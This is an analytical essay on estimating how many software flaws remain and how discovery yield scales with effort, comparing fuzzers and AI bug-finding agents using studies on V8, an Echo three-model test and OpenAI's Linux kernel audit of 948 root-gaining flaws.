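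To check the explanation, they simulated flaws whose probabilities were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale across 32 halvings. With a thousand flaws, the number found rose by a constant amount with each doubling of machines. They call this distribution a power law, which is technically correct but confusing, because it is a borderline case and other power laws behave quite differently.

In the rest of the family, rare flaws outnumber common ones. The number with probabilities between p and p + dp is k·dp/p^(1+α), with α between 0 and 1, so each tenfold range holds 10^α times as many flaws as the easier range before it. The same integral now gives

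dm/dn ∝ n^(α−1), and so m ∝ n^α.

With α = 0.5, ten times the effort yields about 3.2 times as many flaws. In the table below, both searchers have found 60 flaws after a million inputs.

| Inputs run | Flaws, logarithmic yield | Inputs for the next flaw | Flaws, power-law yield (α = 0.5) | Inputs for the next flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 60 | 230,000 | 60 | 33,000 |
| 10 million | 70 | 2.3 million | 190 | 105,000 |
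| 100 million | 80 | 23 million | 600 | 330,000 |
| 1 billion | 90 | 230 million | 1,900 | 1.1 million |

Under the power law, finding the next flaw always takes 1/α times as many inputs as the average flaw so far, which here is twice as many. Under the logarithmic law, it takes 14 times as many after a million inputs, and the ratio keeps rising. Someone who knows a campaign's average can estimate the inputs needed for the next flaw only if they also know which law applies.

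Böhme and Falk illustrate their law with a hypothetical attacker. Suppose Google has stopped finding flaws with 25,000 machines, so it runs 2.5 million for a month, finds five more critical flaws and fixes them. They put the chance that an attacker with five million machines finds another within a month at about 15% or less. Their law implies a much higher chance. If a hundredfold increase in machines yields five flaws, one doubling yields an average of 0.75, which is 15% of the five flaws, not a 15% chance of finding one. The attacker's random inputs also add to those Google has already run. If Google ran n inputs and the attacker runs 2n, the attacker can expect to find as many flaws as Google would by going from n inputs to 3n, which is about 1.2. The chance of finding at least one is then around 70%. An attacker with only as many machines as Google would still have a chance of about 53%.

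### Black-box fuzzing and the power law

In *Empirical analysis and modeling of black-box mutational fuzzing*, Zhao and Liu (2016) estimated the spread of probabilities directly. Their fuzzer flipped random bits in ordinary documents, images, audio and video files and fed the results to Linux programs. The 60,000 runs produced about 4,000 crashes from 363 distinct bugs. A few bugs caused a large share of the crashes, while most appeared only a few times.

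The model covers six programs that had more than 20 bugs each. It ranks the possible outcomes of a run from most to least likely, with "no crash" first. The outcome with rank i has a probability proportional to 1/i^s, so a larger s means that bugs get rare more quickly. The estimated s is 2.21 for the video tool ffmpeg and 3.53 for the image tool jpegtran.

This is equivalent to the power-law spread, because the number of bugs with a probability above 1/n grows as n^(1/s). So α is 1/s, or about 0.45 for ffmpeg and 0.28 for jpegtran. Ten times as many runs should find about 2.8 times as many bugs in ffmpeg and 1.9 times as many in jpegtran.

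The predicted curves followed the actual ones closely for all six programs except autotrace. But Zhao and Liu had chosen each s to make a simulated campaign end with the right number of bugs, so the end of the curve was bound to fit. They could not properly test the power law, because nobody knows a bug's true rank while others remain undiscovered.

The two fuzzing studies disagree, most likely because they looked at different parts of the curve. Zhao and Liu's whole dataset is 60,000 runs, while a single six-hour OSS-Fuzz campaign at a thousand inputs a second is more than 20 million. A yield that starts as a power law could well flatten towards a logarithm later. The studies also used different kinds of fuzzer on different programs.

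Zhao and Liu simulated a contest in which an attacker ran 10,000 inputs and a software company ran 30 times as many. The attacker still found, on average, two bugs in ffmpeg and one in the document viewer xpdf that the company had missed. They also compared how hard each bug was to find with how exploitable an automatic tool rated it, and found no strong relationship, so the rare bugs found late in a campaign may be just as dangerous as the common ones found early.

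### Microsoft's curve and when to stop

A tester who cannot find everything needs a rule for stopping. Microsoft Research's *Equation of a Fuzzing Curve* (2014), by the data scientist Eugene Bobukh, derives one. It starts from a fixed program and a fixed fuzzer whose chance of finding one bug does not depend on what it has already found. Adding up the chances over all bugs gives the same mixture of exponentials as Miller's. Bobukh then replaced the full spread of probabilities with a few groups, each containing aᵢ bugs of equal probability pᵢ:

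U(N) = Σ aᵢ(1 − exp(−pᵢN)).

Here U(N) is the expected number of distinct bugs after N inputs. He reported that one group, which is the Goel-Okumoto curve, fitted real campaigns reasonably well, and that three groups fitted almost perfectly. But three groups have six adjustable parameters, so they would fit nearly any curve that rises and then flattens.

Bobukh did not think the fit could reveal the total number of bugs. If one input in 100,000 triggers each of 50 bugs, and one in 100 million triggers each of 50 more, then after a million inputs the fuzzer has found all of the first group and probably none of the second. The curve of bugs found looks flat at 50. After 100 million inputs, it has reached about 82 and is still climbing. Microsoft Research concludes that only short- or medium-term forecasts are possible, whatever the method of extrapolation. An earlier Microsoft team had run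 one fuzzer for 27 million inputs without seeing its curve flatten.

The stopping rule needs only the cost of the next bug. Let X be the cost of running one input, ΔN the number of inputs needed to find the next bug, Y the cost of handling that bug internally, T the cost of responding to a vulnerability that outsiders discover, and q the chance that they discover it. The tester should stop when

X·ΔN + Y > q·T.

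If T is $100,000, q is 10% and Y is $2,000, searching is worthwhile until the next bug costs more than $8,000. If the yield is logarithmic and each tenfold increase in effort finds ten more bugs, the next bug costs the total spent so far divided by 4.3. The tester therefore stops after spending about $35,000, regardless of the price of an input. If the yield follows a power law with α = 0.5, the tester stops when the average cost per bug reaches $4,000.

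Since nobody can observe the cost of the next bug, Bobukh's practical version of the rule is to stop after spending $8,000 without finding a potentially exploitable bug, restarting the count after each find. Bad luck can end a campaign too early under this rule. If the next such bug costs $4,000 on average, there is a 14% chance that spending $8,000 will find none. The weakest input is q. Bobukh said that, as a security person, he would like to set it at 100%. He also pointed out that an attacker with a government's budget and no need for profit will keep searching past the point where a company stops.

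He thought the spread of probabilities depended more on the fuzzer than on the program, because a crude new fuzzer often finds many bugs after a sophisticated one has stopped finding new ones. He therefore expected twelve different fuzzers running for a month to find more good bugs than one fuzzer running for a year.

### What changes when the searcher can read

Anthropic says its model Claude Opus 4.6 searches for flaws by reading the code and reasoning about it, and by looking at past fixes for clues to similar mistakes (quoted in Schneier on Security's *LLMs are Getting a Lot Better and Faster at Finding and Exploiting Zero-Days*, 2026). With this kind of search, the share of random inputs that trigger a flaw is a poor guide to how hard the flaw is to find. For example, a check for one exact 32-bit number stops nearly every random input, but anyone who reads the code can see which number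 to supply.

However, reading costs far more per attempt. In a talk recorded by It Will Never Work in Theory (2023), Böhme described a bound on how long a cleverer method can spend on each input before random testing overtakes it. Suppose a million fuzzing inputs cost one cent, and an agent finds a given flaw in one out of ten runs at $50 each, or $500 on average. If one random input in a billion triggers the flaw, fuzzing finds it for about $10. At one in a trillion, fuzzing costs about $10,000, far more than the agent. Many flaws in a program's logic can't be found by fuzzing at any price because, as Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) notes, they rarely cause the kind of failure that automated tools detect.

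The assumption of independent draws can still hold between an agent's runs, although it fails within a single run, where each step depends on the last. If every run starts afresh with the same instructions and code, each run finds flaw i with some fixed probability pᵢ, and the mixture formula applies with runs in place of inputs. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)? (2025)* applies the same mathematics to language models answering questions repeatedly. On any one problem, the chance of failing every time falls exponentially with the number of attempts. Averaged over many problems, performance follows a power law, provided that enough problems have success rates close to zero. One model without that tail of very hard problems did not follow the power law.

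Runs are no longer independent when a fuzzer learns from earlier finds. The system in *Agentic Fuzzing* (2026) starts from a known bug, works out its root cause, and searches the codebase for other places with the same mistake. One find then makes several others more likely, so the curve can get steeper after a discovery, which is impossible under a mixture of exponentials. Bobukh handled fuzzers that learn by counting each cluster of 3 to 15 bugs as a single bug. Ozment did the same for OpenBSD, but some dependence remained.

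An agent or its operator can also choose where to look. If the runs start with the most promising files, as in Anthropic's search of OpenBSD, yields fall later even if every file is equally hard to search. Dividing the code into parts keeps yields steadier. *PROBE* (Paina, Müller and colleagues, 2026) asked agents to find bugs of all kinds in 20 software projects. Agents that had to audit a whole project at once found less than 1% of the bugs that maintainers later fixed. Splitting the projects into 740 small sets of files, with a separate session for each, raised that share roughly tenfold. During such a sweep, each session covers new code, so finds should rise roughly in proportion to effort. Returns diminish once the sweep is complete and sessions go over the same files again.

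Some searches end because they work through a finite list. In *The History Is the Detector*, Wu, Eykholt and colleagues (2026) turned 2,710 past security fixes into 1,033 rules, listed every place in a program that matched a rule, and had agents check what was left after some filtering that took little compute. Böhme and Falk's laws do not cover the fuzzing equivalent, which works through a fixed list of inputs, so they excluded it. Once the list runs out, spending more on the same rules finds new flaws only if the agents missed something the first time.

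### Yield against tokens and dollars

In 2025 and 2026, several groups measured how an AI searcher's yield grows with effort. We can compare their results using the exponent α, though none of the measurements is good enough to establish that yield follows a power law.

Paina and colleagues varied how long OpenAI's models reasoned before answering. For GPT-5.6 Luna, the cost of auditing all 20 projects rose from $8 to $131 and the number of findings rose from 2,027 to 6,636, which gives an α of 0.42. Neither law fits the two intermediate settings exactly. Each doubling of cost added about 820 findings over the first step, 1,200 over the second and 1,300 over the third, so growth was faster than logarithmic. Over the same steps, α fell from 0.50 to 0.46 and then 0.32, so growth was slower than any fixed power law. The findings include ordinary bugs, most of which do not affect security.

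The security company Cantina has published the most data on long searches. *What we learned hunting for bugs in over 1500 codebases with AI* covers 1,610 commercial runs of the company's system, Apex, and reports that findings grow as compute to the power 0.54. (It says that doubling compute adds about 40% more findings, but an exponent of 0.54 gives 45%.) Among long audits, 24% levelled off and 74% were still following a power law when they stopped. After rescaling, the audits that levelled off fitted the curve t/(1 + t), the simplest form of Littlewood's model, in which the number of bugs is finite and some are found at higher rates than others. Around its halfway point, that curve looks like a power law with an exponent near 0.5, so a typical exponent of 0.54 is compatible with a ceiling not far ahead. Cantina sells Apex and counts a finding as valid when Apex's own checker accepts it.

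Cantina's results also support Zhao and Liu on severity. Critical flaws made up 5–11% of findings in every tenth of an audit, and the share of high-severity flaws fell only from 34% in the first tenth to 23% in the last.

Repeating the same scan gives a cleaner measure, because each run is an equal unit of effort. *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026) ran identical scans five times and compared the reports with those of Snyk's conventional code scanner. Of the scanner's findings that the models reported at all, 85% appeared in all five runs, so repetition added little. The models also made 161 distinct reports that the scanner had not, 80 of them in only one run. Based on the published frequencies, one run would produce an average of 71 such reports, two about 104, and four 145. This growth is close to a power law with α = 0.5, but some of the reports are probably false alarms. A model can keep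 producing new false alarms long after it stops finding real vulnerabilities, so a curve of unchecked reports may never flatten.

*HoF-Bench* (2026) avoids this problem by counting only known flaws that AI systems originally discovered, 95 in all. In a single pass, one model found 68% of the flaws it found in four. Wu and colleagues ran the same AI scan ten times and got 243 distinct findings, 56 of which appeared in every run. Three runs found 75.8% of the total.

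| Source | What it counts | Increase in effort | Increase in count | Implied α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paina and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Luna | Reported bugs | 16 times the cost | 3.3 times | 0.42 |
| Paina and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol | Reported bugs | 4.3 times the cost | 2.1 times | 0.52 |
| Cantina | Findings its own checker accepts | Varies by run | Varies by run | 0.54 |
| *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* | Reports the scanner did not make | 1 run to 5 | 2.3 times | 0.51 |
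| *HoF-Bench* | Known flaws | 1 run to 4 | 1.5 times | 0.28 |
| Wu and colleagues | Reported findings | 3 runs to 10 | 1.3 times | 0.23 |

All of these exponents are well below 1, so diminishing returns apply to agents as well as to fuzzers. The table does not show which law holds late in a search, because all the measurements except Cantina's span at most a sixteenfold increase in effort. Over that range, early in a search, a logarithmic curve can look like a power law with an exponent of 0.3 or 0.5. The two columns of the earlier table give a more meaningful comparison, since the laws differ there by a factor of about 20 after a thousandfold increase.

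A separate measurement supports a logarithmic relationship. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave models up to 50 million tokens for each attempt at its private cybersecurity tasks. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that each doubling of tokens raised the success rate by about the same absolute amount. Models solved about 8% of the tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Newer models gained more from large budgets than older ones, so the slope depends on the model as well as the tasks. However, the trend cannot continue indefinitely because a success rate cannot exceed 100%, and solving a set task is different from finding an unknown flaw.

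Extra effort does not always help. In *VulnLLM-R* (2025), raising the number of parallel queries from one to 16 did not consistently improve detection. In *Where Do the Tokens Go?*, Lu and Chen (2026) gave four agents the same ten tasks, each requiring an input that crashes a real program. Three of the agents used the same language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, but OpenCode succeeded on all ten tasks for $8.58 in total, while Cybench succeeded on five for $49.34 and EnIGMA on five for $21.06. Agents that fail tend to keep using tokens until time runs out, so plotting success against tokens across different agents or tasks can make effort look useless or even harmful. A discovery curve needs one searcher, one codebase and a budget fixed in advance. A single total, such as the 948 Linux flaws that OpenAI's system found for $1.2 million, gives the average cost per flaw but does not show how many more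 flaws additional spending would find.

Bobukh's advice to vary the searcher seems to carry over. In *HoF-Bench*, four passes by the best model found 65 of the 95 known flaws for $128, while twelve passes divided among three cheap models found 70 for $66. Different models evidently have different probabilities of detecting the same flaw, and the overlap between their finds can also be used to estimate how many flaws remain.

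## Chrome's JavaScript engine: estimating what is left from overlap

V8 is the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the JavaScript in web pages. Google uses two automated systems to search it for flaws. Fuzzilli, a fuzzer, writes JavaScript programs and runs them on V8. Big Sleep, an AI agent, reads recent code changes and writes a test case for any bug it finds. In *Fuzzers vs. AI*, Groß (2026), a researcher on Google's Project Zero security team, compared what the two systems reported from April to September 2026. Which system did better depends on what counts as a find.

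| | Fuzzilli | Big Sleep |
|---|---|---|
| All bug reports | 316 | 441 |
| Reports classed as vulnerabilities | 178 | 95 |
| Actionable vulnerabilities | 37 | 45 |

Many of Big Sleep's early reports concerned V8's configuration, including a mechanism that was meant to block unsafe settings but did not yet work properly. These bugs were real but had little effect on security, so Groß restricted the list to vulnerabilities. The list still included duplicates and reports of intended behaviour. On 11 May, for example, Google's crash-sorting system, Clusterfuzz, filed a Fuzzilli report and closed it the same day because the test case had stopped crashing V8. Groß thinks this was most likely a duplicate report of a flaw that somebody had just fixed, and that Clusterfuzz failed to match the two crashes because they looked slightly different. He therefore kept only "actionable" reports, meaning those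 that had led to at least one fix and that nobody had marked as duplicates or intended behaviour.

Groß calls the final score roughly a tie, and chance alone could easily produce a gap of eight. He gives no cost per vulnerability, because Google has not tuned either system to find flaws as cheaply as possible. Without a measure of search effort, we can't place these counts on a discovery curve, but we can still use the overlap between two searchers' findings to estimate how many flaws remain.

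### Why the overlap came out at both 25% and 60%

Groß reports a 25% overlap between the bugs that the two systems found during those six months. He warns that this comparison tends to underestimate overlap. Project Zero therefore also ran experiments on vulnerabilities that people had reported since 2023, and found an overlap of roughly 60%.

Quick repairs probably explain part of the difference. Fuzzilli usually starts testing a change within a few hours, while Big Sleep runs once a day. If one system reports a flaw and a developer fixes it promptly, the flaw may be gone before the other can find it. Two sightings of one flaw can also look like two flaws, as the report from 11 May shows.

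Experiments on past vulnerabilities remove the effect of who reports a flaw first. However, they test whether a system could find a flaw, not whether it did so in daily use, so the 60% is closer to a measure of overlap between the sets of flaws each side can find. Big Sleep's language model may also have been trained on text about some of the older flaws, which would raise the figure.

Groß concludes that, on either figure, a substantial portion of the vulnerabilities were within reach of only one of the two approaches, and he recommends using both. Team Atlanta's *More CPUs Won't Find More Bugs* reports a similar result for Java programs. The fuzzer Jazzer missed 46 vulnerabilities in a benchmark, and the team's AI system, Gondar, produced working exploits for 35 of them.

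### Capture-recapture

Biologists use overlap to count animals they cannot see all at once, and Geer (2015), in *The Undiscovered*, applied the method to software flaws. Catch 41 frogs in a pond, mark them and let them go. A week later, catch 62 frogs and find that 6 have marks. If the second catch is a fair sample of the pond, the marked share of the catch should match the marked share of the whole pond, so 6/62 = 41/N. In general, if two searchers find n₁ and n₂ flaws and have m in common,

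N = n₁n₂ / m.

For the frogs, N is about 424. The formula tends to overestimate N when m is small, so Geer recommends (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1)/(m + 1) − 1 instead, which gives 377.

To apply this to V8 we need m, the number of flaws both systems found, but Groß's summary gives the overlap only as a percentage, with no denominator. The most natural reading is that the shared flaws are 25% of all distinct flaws found. Then m/(37 + 45 − m) = 0.25, so m is about 16 and N, the estimated total, is about 104. The two systems would have found 66 distinct flaws and missed 38. The table also shows the results if the 25% is a share of one system's finds, and if the 60% overlap from the experiments held for the same six months.

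| Denominator | Shared at 25% | Total | Not found | Shared at 60% | Total | Not found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All distinct flaws | 16 | 104 | 38 | 31 | 54 | 3 |
| Big Sleep's 45 | 11 | 151 | 80 | 27 | 62 | 7 |
| Fuzzilli's 37 | 9 | 185 | 112 | 22 | 76 | 16 |

The number of flaws that both systems missed could therefore be anywhere from 3 to 112. Chance variation is a smaller problem, because the estimate of 104 has a standard error of about 14, which is not enough to bring it down to 54.

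The rule for actionable reports also means that a system loses credit for a shared flaw if someone marks its later report as a duplicate, but capture-recapture requires counting that flaw for both systems. Suppose this happened every time, so that the 82 actionable vulnerabilities are all distinct, and that the systems shared a quarter of them, about 20. Adding back the lost finds, half to each system, raises the counts to 47 and 55, and N to about 129.

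Geer notes that the method assumes the population does not change between captures, but V8 changes every day. Both systems look for bugs in newly added code, so N is mostly the number of flaws that developers introduced in those six months. A total of 104 would mean about 17 new flaws a month. It would not measure how many flaws from earlier years are still in V8, because neither system was concentrating on the old code. Developers will introduce more flaws in the next six months even if the two systems find every flaw in this batch.

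### Searchers that are too alike or too different

Another of Geer's assumptions is that every frog is equally easy to catch. Flaws are not, as the wide spread of detection probabilities in fuzzing campaigns showed. What matters for capture-recapture is whether the flaws that are easy for one searcher are also easy for the other. If searcher A finds a given flaw with probability p_A and searcher B finds it with probability p_B, the estimate comes out at about

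N × (average of p_A)(average of p_B) / (average of p_A·p_B).

The estimate is too low when the two probabilities rise and fall together, because the denominator is then larger than the numerator, and too high when one tends to be high where the other is low. For example, a program might have 100 flaws, in two groups of 50, and two searchers that each find 50 flaws on average.

| | A and B on the first group | A and B on the second group | Shared | Estimated total |
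|---|---|---|---|---|
| All flaws equally easy | 50%, 50% | 50%, 50% | 25 | 100 |
| Both find the same flaws easy | 80%, 80% | 20%, 20% | 34 | 74 |
| Each is good at a different group | 80%, 20% | 20%, 80% | 16 | 156 |

Repeated runs of one model are the clearest case of searchers that are too alike. In *HoF-Bench*, a single pass found on average 68% of the known flaws that the same model found in four passes. If a model were equally likely to find each of those flaws in every pass, about 21% of them would have turned up in all four, but 38% did. Differences between models may account for some of the excess, but much of it must come from flaws that a model finds nearly every time, so an estimate of the remaining flaws based on two passes of one model would be too low.

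Using different models makes the searchers less alike, but only slightly in this benchmark. One pass from each of the four leading models found an average of 68 of the 95 flaws, compared with 65 for four passes of the best model. All ten models together, with four passes each, found 84, and none of those forty runs found the other 11.

For V8, the biases work in both directions. Some flaws are probably easy for both systems to find, which lowers the estimate. Two other effects raise it: a fuzzer and a code-reading agent have different strengths, and quick repairs remove flaws before the second system can find them. I can't usefully guess the combined effect without knowing the size of each, and Project Zero's two overlap figures are too far apart to determine that.

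Flaws that neither searcher can find do not affect the estimate. If the program in the table had another 100 of them, every count would stay the same. The estimate can also include missing flaws when neither searcher has any left to find. Suppose two searchers have each found all 60 flaws they can find, with 30 in common. Together they have found 90, but the formula gives a total of 120. It is therefore risky to put the 60% from Project Zero's experiments into the formula. If that figure measures what the systems are able to find, we can infer little from it about how much of that they had found by September.

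### Removal: two hunts of equal effort

Geer's second method needs only one searcher, who hunts twice for the same length of time and removes every catch. Suppose each hunt catches a share p of whatever is there. The first catch is n₁ = pN, and the second is n₂ = p(N − n₁), which equals (1 − p)n₁. Therefore p = 1 − n₂/n₁, and

N = n₁/p = n₁² / (n₁ − n₂).

Aggarwal and Singh, in *The New Era of AI Vulnerability Discovery*, work through two examples for HackerOne, a company that runs bug-bounty programmes. If one team finds 80 flaws and another then finds 60, the estimated total is 320. If an AI system finds 800 and then 720, the estimate is 8,000. They use the contrast to argue that flaws are "dense", meaning so numerous that fixing one makes no noticeable difference. But both pairs of numbers are invented, so the examples show only what dense flaws would look like.

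The estimate is also very sensitive to chance, because it divides by the difference between two noisy counts. With catches of 80 and 60, the difference of 20 has a standard deviation of about 12. A difference of 32 would have given a total of 200, and a difference of 8 a total of 800. If the two catches are equal, the formula divides by zero.

*Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries* (2026) compares seven models at finding bugs in the compiled code of the Windows kernel, and counts the distinct bugs each model finds as it uses more tokens. In three successive intervals of a million output tokens per session, a Grok model found 18, 6 and 1 new bugs. Extrapolating from the first two counts gives an estimated total of 18²/(18 − 6) = 27 bugs, with about two expected in the third interval. The actual count of one is close to that, and with 25 bugs found, the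 search looks nearly complete.

The search was nearly complete only for Grok. OpenAI's Sol found 116 bugs in the same benchmark, 51 of them in its first million tokens per session. If Sol also finds a fixed share of the remaining bugs in each interval, those two figures imply a total of about 190, whereas the same method gives 27 from Grok's results. The estimate of 27 also assumes that Grok searched equally well throughout. An agent that loses track of its work late in a long session would find fewer and fewer bugs even if many were left.

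Removal is really the Goel-Okumoto curve drawn through two points, so it too misses any long tail of hard flaws.

### Good-Turing: what the next run will find

That tail may be so long that a total is not worth estimating. Paina and colleagues found that the results of repeated AI searches fitted a statistical model with a stable core of likely findings and an infinite pool of rare ones. Under that model, we can't usefully estimate how many findings remain, but we can still estimate how many new ones the next run will produce.

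Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed a way to answer this kind of question during their wartime work on German codes. Suppose we have made n observations and have seen f₁ kinds of thing exactly once. The probability that the next observation will be of a new kind is about

f₁ / n.

This is because any of the n observations could have come last, and it would then have been new only if its kind appeared nowhere else in the data, which is true of f₁ of the n observations. The argument doesn't require the kinds to be equally common or finite in number.

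Marcel Böhme has used this estimate to study residual risk, the chance that the next input would reveal a flaw when a campaign has found none. The "kinds" can be parts of the program that the inputs reach. Suppose a fuzzer has run ten million inputs, and 50 branches of the code were each reached by only one of them. The chance that the next input reaches a new branch is then about 50 in ten million, or 1 in 200,000. If every input that reveals a new flaw also reaches a new branch, the residual risk is no higher than that.

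The estimate works best for a black-box fuzzer. With a greybox fuzzer, rare parts of the program become easier to reach as the campaign goes on. Böhme and his colleagues found that estimators for black-box fuzzing can substantially understate the risk in greybox campaigns, so an engineer who relied on them might stop fuzzing far too early.

With AI agents, one observation can be a whole run, which can produce many reports, so f₁/n becomes the expected number of new reports in the next run. Across Snyk's five identical scans, 80 reports appeared in only one scan and had not been made by its conventional scanner. A sixth scan should therefore produce about 80/5 = 16 more such reports. These forecasts are fairly reliable for up to about as many additional runs as the searcher has already made, and get much worse beyond that.

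### Three models and 121 issues

Capture-recapture extends to more than two searchers, such as the three AI models that the company Echo tested in November 2026. *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Echo gave the same code from three widely used open-source projects to Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The models produced 446 findings, which Echo reduced to 121 distinct potential issues by removing repeats, false positives, unreachable code and documented behaviour. Of these, 100 were found by only one model, 20 by two models and one by all three.

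The statistician Anne Chao devised an estimator for data like these. It uses the issues that turned up once (f₁) and twice (f₂) to estimate how many never turned up. Suppose each of three searchers has the same chance p of finding each of N issues. On average, f₁ = 3Np(1 − p)² and f₂ = 3Np²(1 − p). Therefore

f₁² / (3f₂) = N(1 − p)³,

which is the number that all three miss. For Echo's test this is 100²/60, or about 167, and adding the 121 gives a total of about 288. (The version for large numbers of searchers divides by 2f₂ and would give 371, which is too high for only three.) If some issues are harder to find than others, the true number missed is larger, so statisticians treat Chao's figure as a lower bound. That protection disappears if the models have different strengths, which can push the estimate above the true total.

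If there are 288 issues in total, each model had a one-in-six chance of finding each one. Three models searching independently would then all find the same issue 288/216, or 1.3, times on average. In Echo, this happened once. Echo's headline result, the lack of common findings, is therefore what we would expect if each model missed most of the issues at random, and it is not evidence that the models specialise in different kinds of flaw, although they may.

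Echo is a software supply chain vendor, according to Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked by a human*, and a result that makes any single model look inadequate suits its business. The more serious problem is that the estimate of 288 depends on the quality of the 121 issues. Models seldom produce the same false alarm, so most false alarms are counted among the issues that only one model found (f₁), and Chao's formula squares that count. Failing to recognise that two models have described the same flaw distorts the estimate just as much, because it adds two issues to f₁ and removes one from f₂.

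| Echo's data | Distinct issues | Found by one model | Found by two | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 121 | 100 | 20 | 288 |
| If 30 single-model issues are false | 91 | 70 | 20 | 173 |
| If 20 single-model issues are 10 matching pairs | 111 | 80 | 30 | 182 |

Echo's own checks suggest that errors of this size are possible. Automated testing of the 55 issues that models had rated High or Critical confirmed 31 at High severity. An issue with a lower rating can still be real, but the downgrades show how unreliable the models' first judgements were.

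Overlap in reports can also understate overlap in what the models detected. In one JavaScript package with more than 350 million monthly downloads, GLM-5.3 rated an issue Critical and Mythos rated it High, while Sol classified it as documented behaviour. Mitchell reports that testing reduced the rating to Low. Sol had evidently examined the same behaviour and judged it not to be a vulnerability, so a count of shared reports would wrongly count the issue as one Sol missed.

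## The Linux kernel: 948 flaws for $1.2 million

Linux runs Android phones, cloud servers and supercomputers, and its kernel has more than 40 million lines of source code. In mid-October 2026 OpenAI ran a system of AI agents on the current version, looking for flaws that let someone with a limited account take full control of the machine. Security engineers call this local privilege escalation and call full control "root". OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root*, published on 4 November, reports that one run validated 948 such flaws and drafted patches for them. The run cost $1.2 million in model use, not counting the time of the people who built the system and reviewed its results. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Cyber Model Found Ways to Attack Nearly 1,000 Linux Flaws* (2026) names the model as GPT-6 Cyber.

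OpenAI recorded its effort to the dollar, but the two totals alone cannot show how many flaws remain.

### From 5,034 targets to 948 flaws

The first agents, which OpenAI calls scouts, went through the kernel's files and directories and picked out security-relevant code that a user with few privileges can reach. According to Spider's Web's *AI zrobiła audyt Linuksa. Znalazła 948 dziur* (2026), they chose 5,034 targets with about 2.8 million lines of code, or 7% of the kernel, for $3,426. Analyst agents then read the targets and flagged 2,308 possible flaws in 12 hours.

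A third group of agents tried to reproduce each possible flaw by writing a test program and running it on a virtual machine with tools that detect memory errors. They reproduced 1,724 of them (74.7%) in 30 hours, according to *$1279 за каждый root. OpenAI натравила ИИ на ядро Linux* (Antipov, 2026). The other 584 may include real flaws, because the agents lacked the time or the right conditions to confirm them.

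Other agents tried to write exploits for the reproduced flaws on a standard version of Linux with its normal protections on. They produced 1,169 exploits that gain root and 291 demonstrations that leak information. Some exploits used the same flaw, so OpenAI compared the variants and the fixes they would need, and counted 948 distinct flaws.

| Stage | Count | Cost of the whole run per item |
|---|---|---|
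| Possible flaws | 2,308 | $526 |
| Reproduced flaws | 1,724 | $704 |
| Exploits that gain root | 1,169 | $1,038 |
| Distinct flaws with such an exploit | 948 | $1,280 |

(Most reports give the last figure as $1,279. The division comes to a cent short of $1,280, the figure that Kovacs (2026), in *AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws*, uses.)

A growth model needs the number of distinct flaws found, exploitable or not, and the table doesn't give it. The count of 1,724 probably includes repeats. If repeats were as common there as among the exploits, the distinct total would be about 1,400. The count of 948 has no repeats, but it leaves out every flaw for which the agents failed to write an exploit. A system that got better at writing exploits would therefore raise that count without finding any new flaws.

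A working exploit may not use the flaw it is credited to. In an early run, OpenAI checked 200 successful attacks and found that 20 had gained root through a different flaw from the one assigned to the agent. An automatic check that tests only whether the agent gained root would miss these errors. OpenAI later tightened the procedure. A 10% error rate in the October run would have affected about 95 of the 948 flaws.

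### Flaws that other people were already discussing

Ten days after the run began, Linux developers had merged fixes for 61 of the flaws, were preparing patches for another 43, and were publicly discussing 299. Fadilpašić (2026), in *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel*, also reports that a third were under public discussion. Leong (2026), in *OpenAI Just Found Nearly 1,000 Ways To Gain Root Access In Linux*, writes that the system "found and fixed" nearly 1,000 flaws, but most of the fixes were still drafts.

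The 299 could measure overlap. Radar Digital's *OpenAI generates 948 root exploits on Linux for US$ 1.2 million* (2026) notes that these figures partly reflect the Linux community's own work, so other people had evidently found some of the flaws independently. But developers may have been discussing other flaws only because OpenAI had just reported them.

Even if all 299 were independent finds, a capture-recapture estimate would also require the number of root-gaining flaws other people had found in the same 7% of the kernel, including those OpenAI missed. If that number was 400, the estimated total is 948 × 400/299, or about 1,270. If it was 1,000, the estimate is about 3,170. Without that number, we can conclude only that other people had found up to about a third of the flaws OpenAI found.

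### Average and marginal cost

OpenAI compared its costs with past prizes at the hacking contests Pwn2Own and TyphoonPWN. At those rates, 948 exploits would be worth $18.9 million to $66.3 million, or roughly $20,000 to $70,000 each. Nobody paid those sums, and prizes for rare exploits would presumably fall if someone submitted a thousand of them. Even so, $1,280 per flaw was a bargain for the flaws already found.

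The marginal cost could be much higher than $1,280. Part of that money went to writing exploits and patches rather than to searching, and that work probably costs about the same whether a flaw is found early or late.

The total flaw count and total spending are not enough to estimate how many flaws will eventually be found. Two hypothetical Goel-Okumoto curves can both pass through 948 flaws at $1.21 million, even if one has an eventual total of 1,000 flaws and the other 5,000. For simplicity, both curves treat all of the money as search effort.

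| | Pool of 1,000 | Pool of 5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Found after half the money | 772 | 499 |
| Found after all of it | 948 | 948 |
| Cost of the next flaw | $7,900 | $1,400 |
| Found by spending the same again | 49 more | 768 more |
| Still not found after that | 3 | 3,284 |

For a defender who values preventing one such exploit at $20,000, it makes sense to spend another $380,000 to find about 31 more flaws if the pool is the smaller one, or another $15 million to find about 3,760 if it is the larger one.

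The usual way to tell the curves apart is to count the distinct flaws found at several points during the search, but Antipov and Radar Digital give only the totals for each stage. Even a full log might not help, because the scouts divided the code into separate targets. If the agents visit each target once, in random order, they will have found about 474 flaws after spending half the money, whatever the size of the pool.

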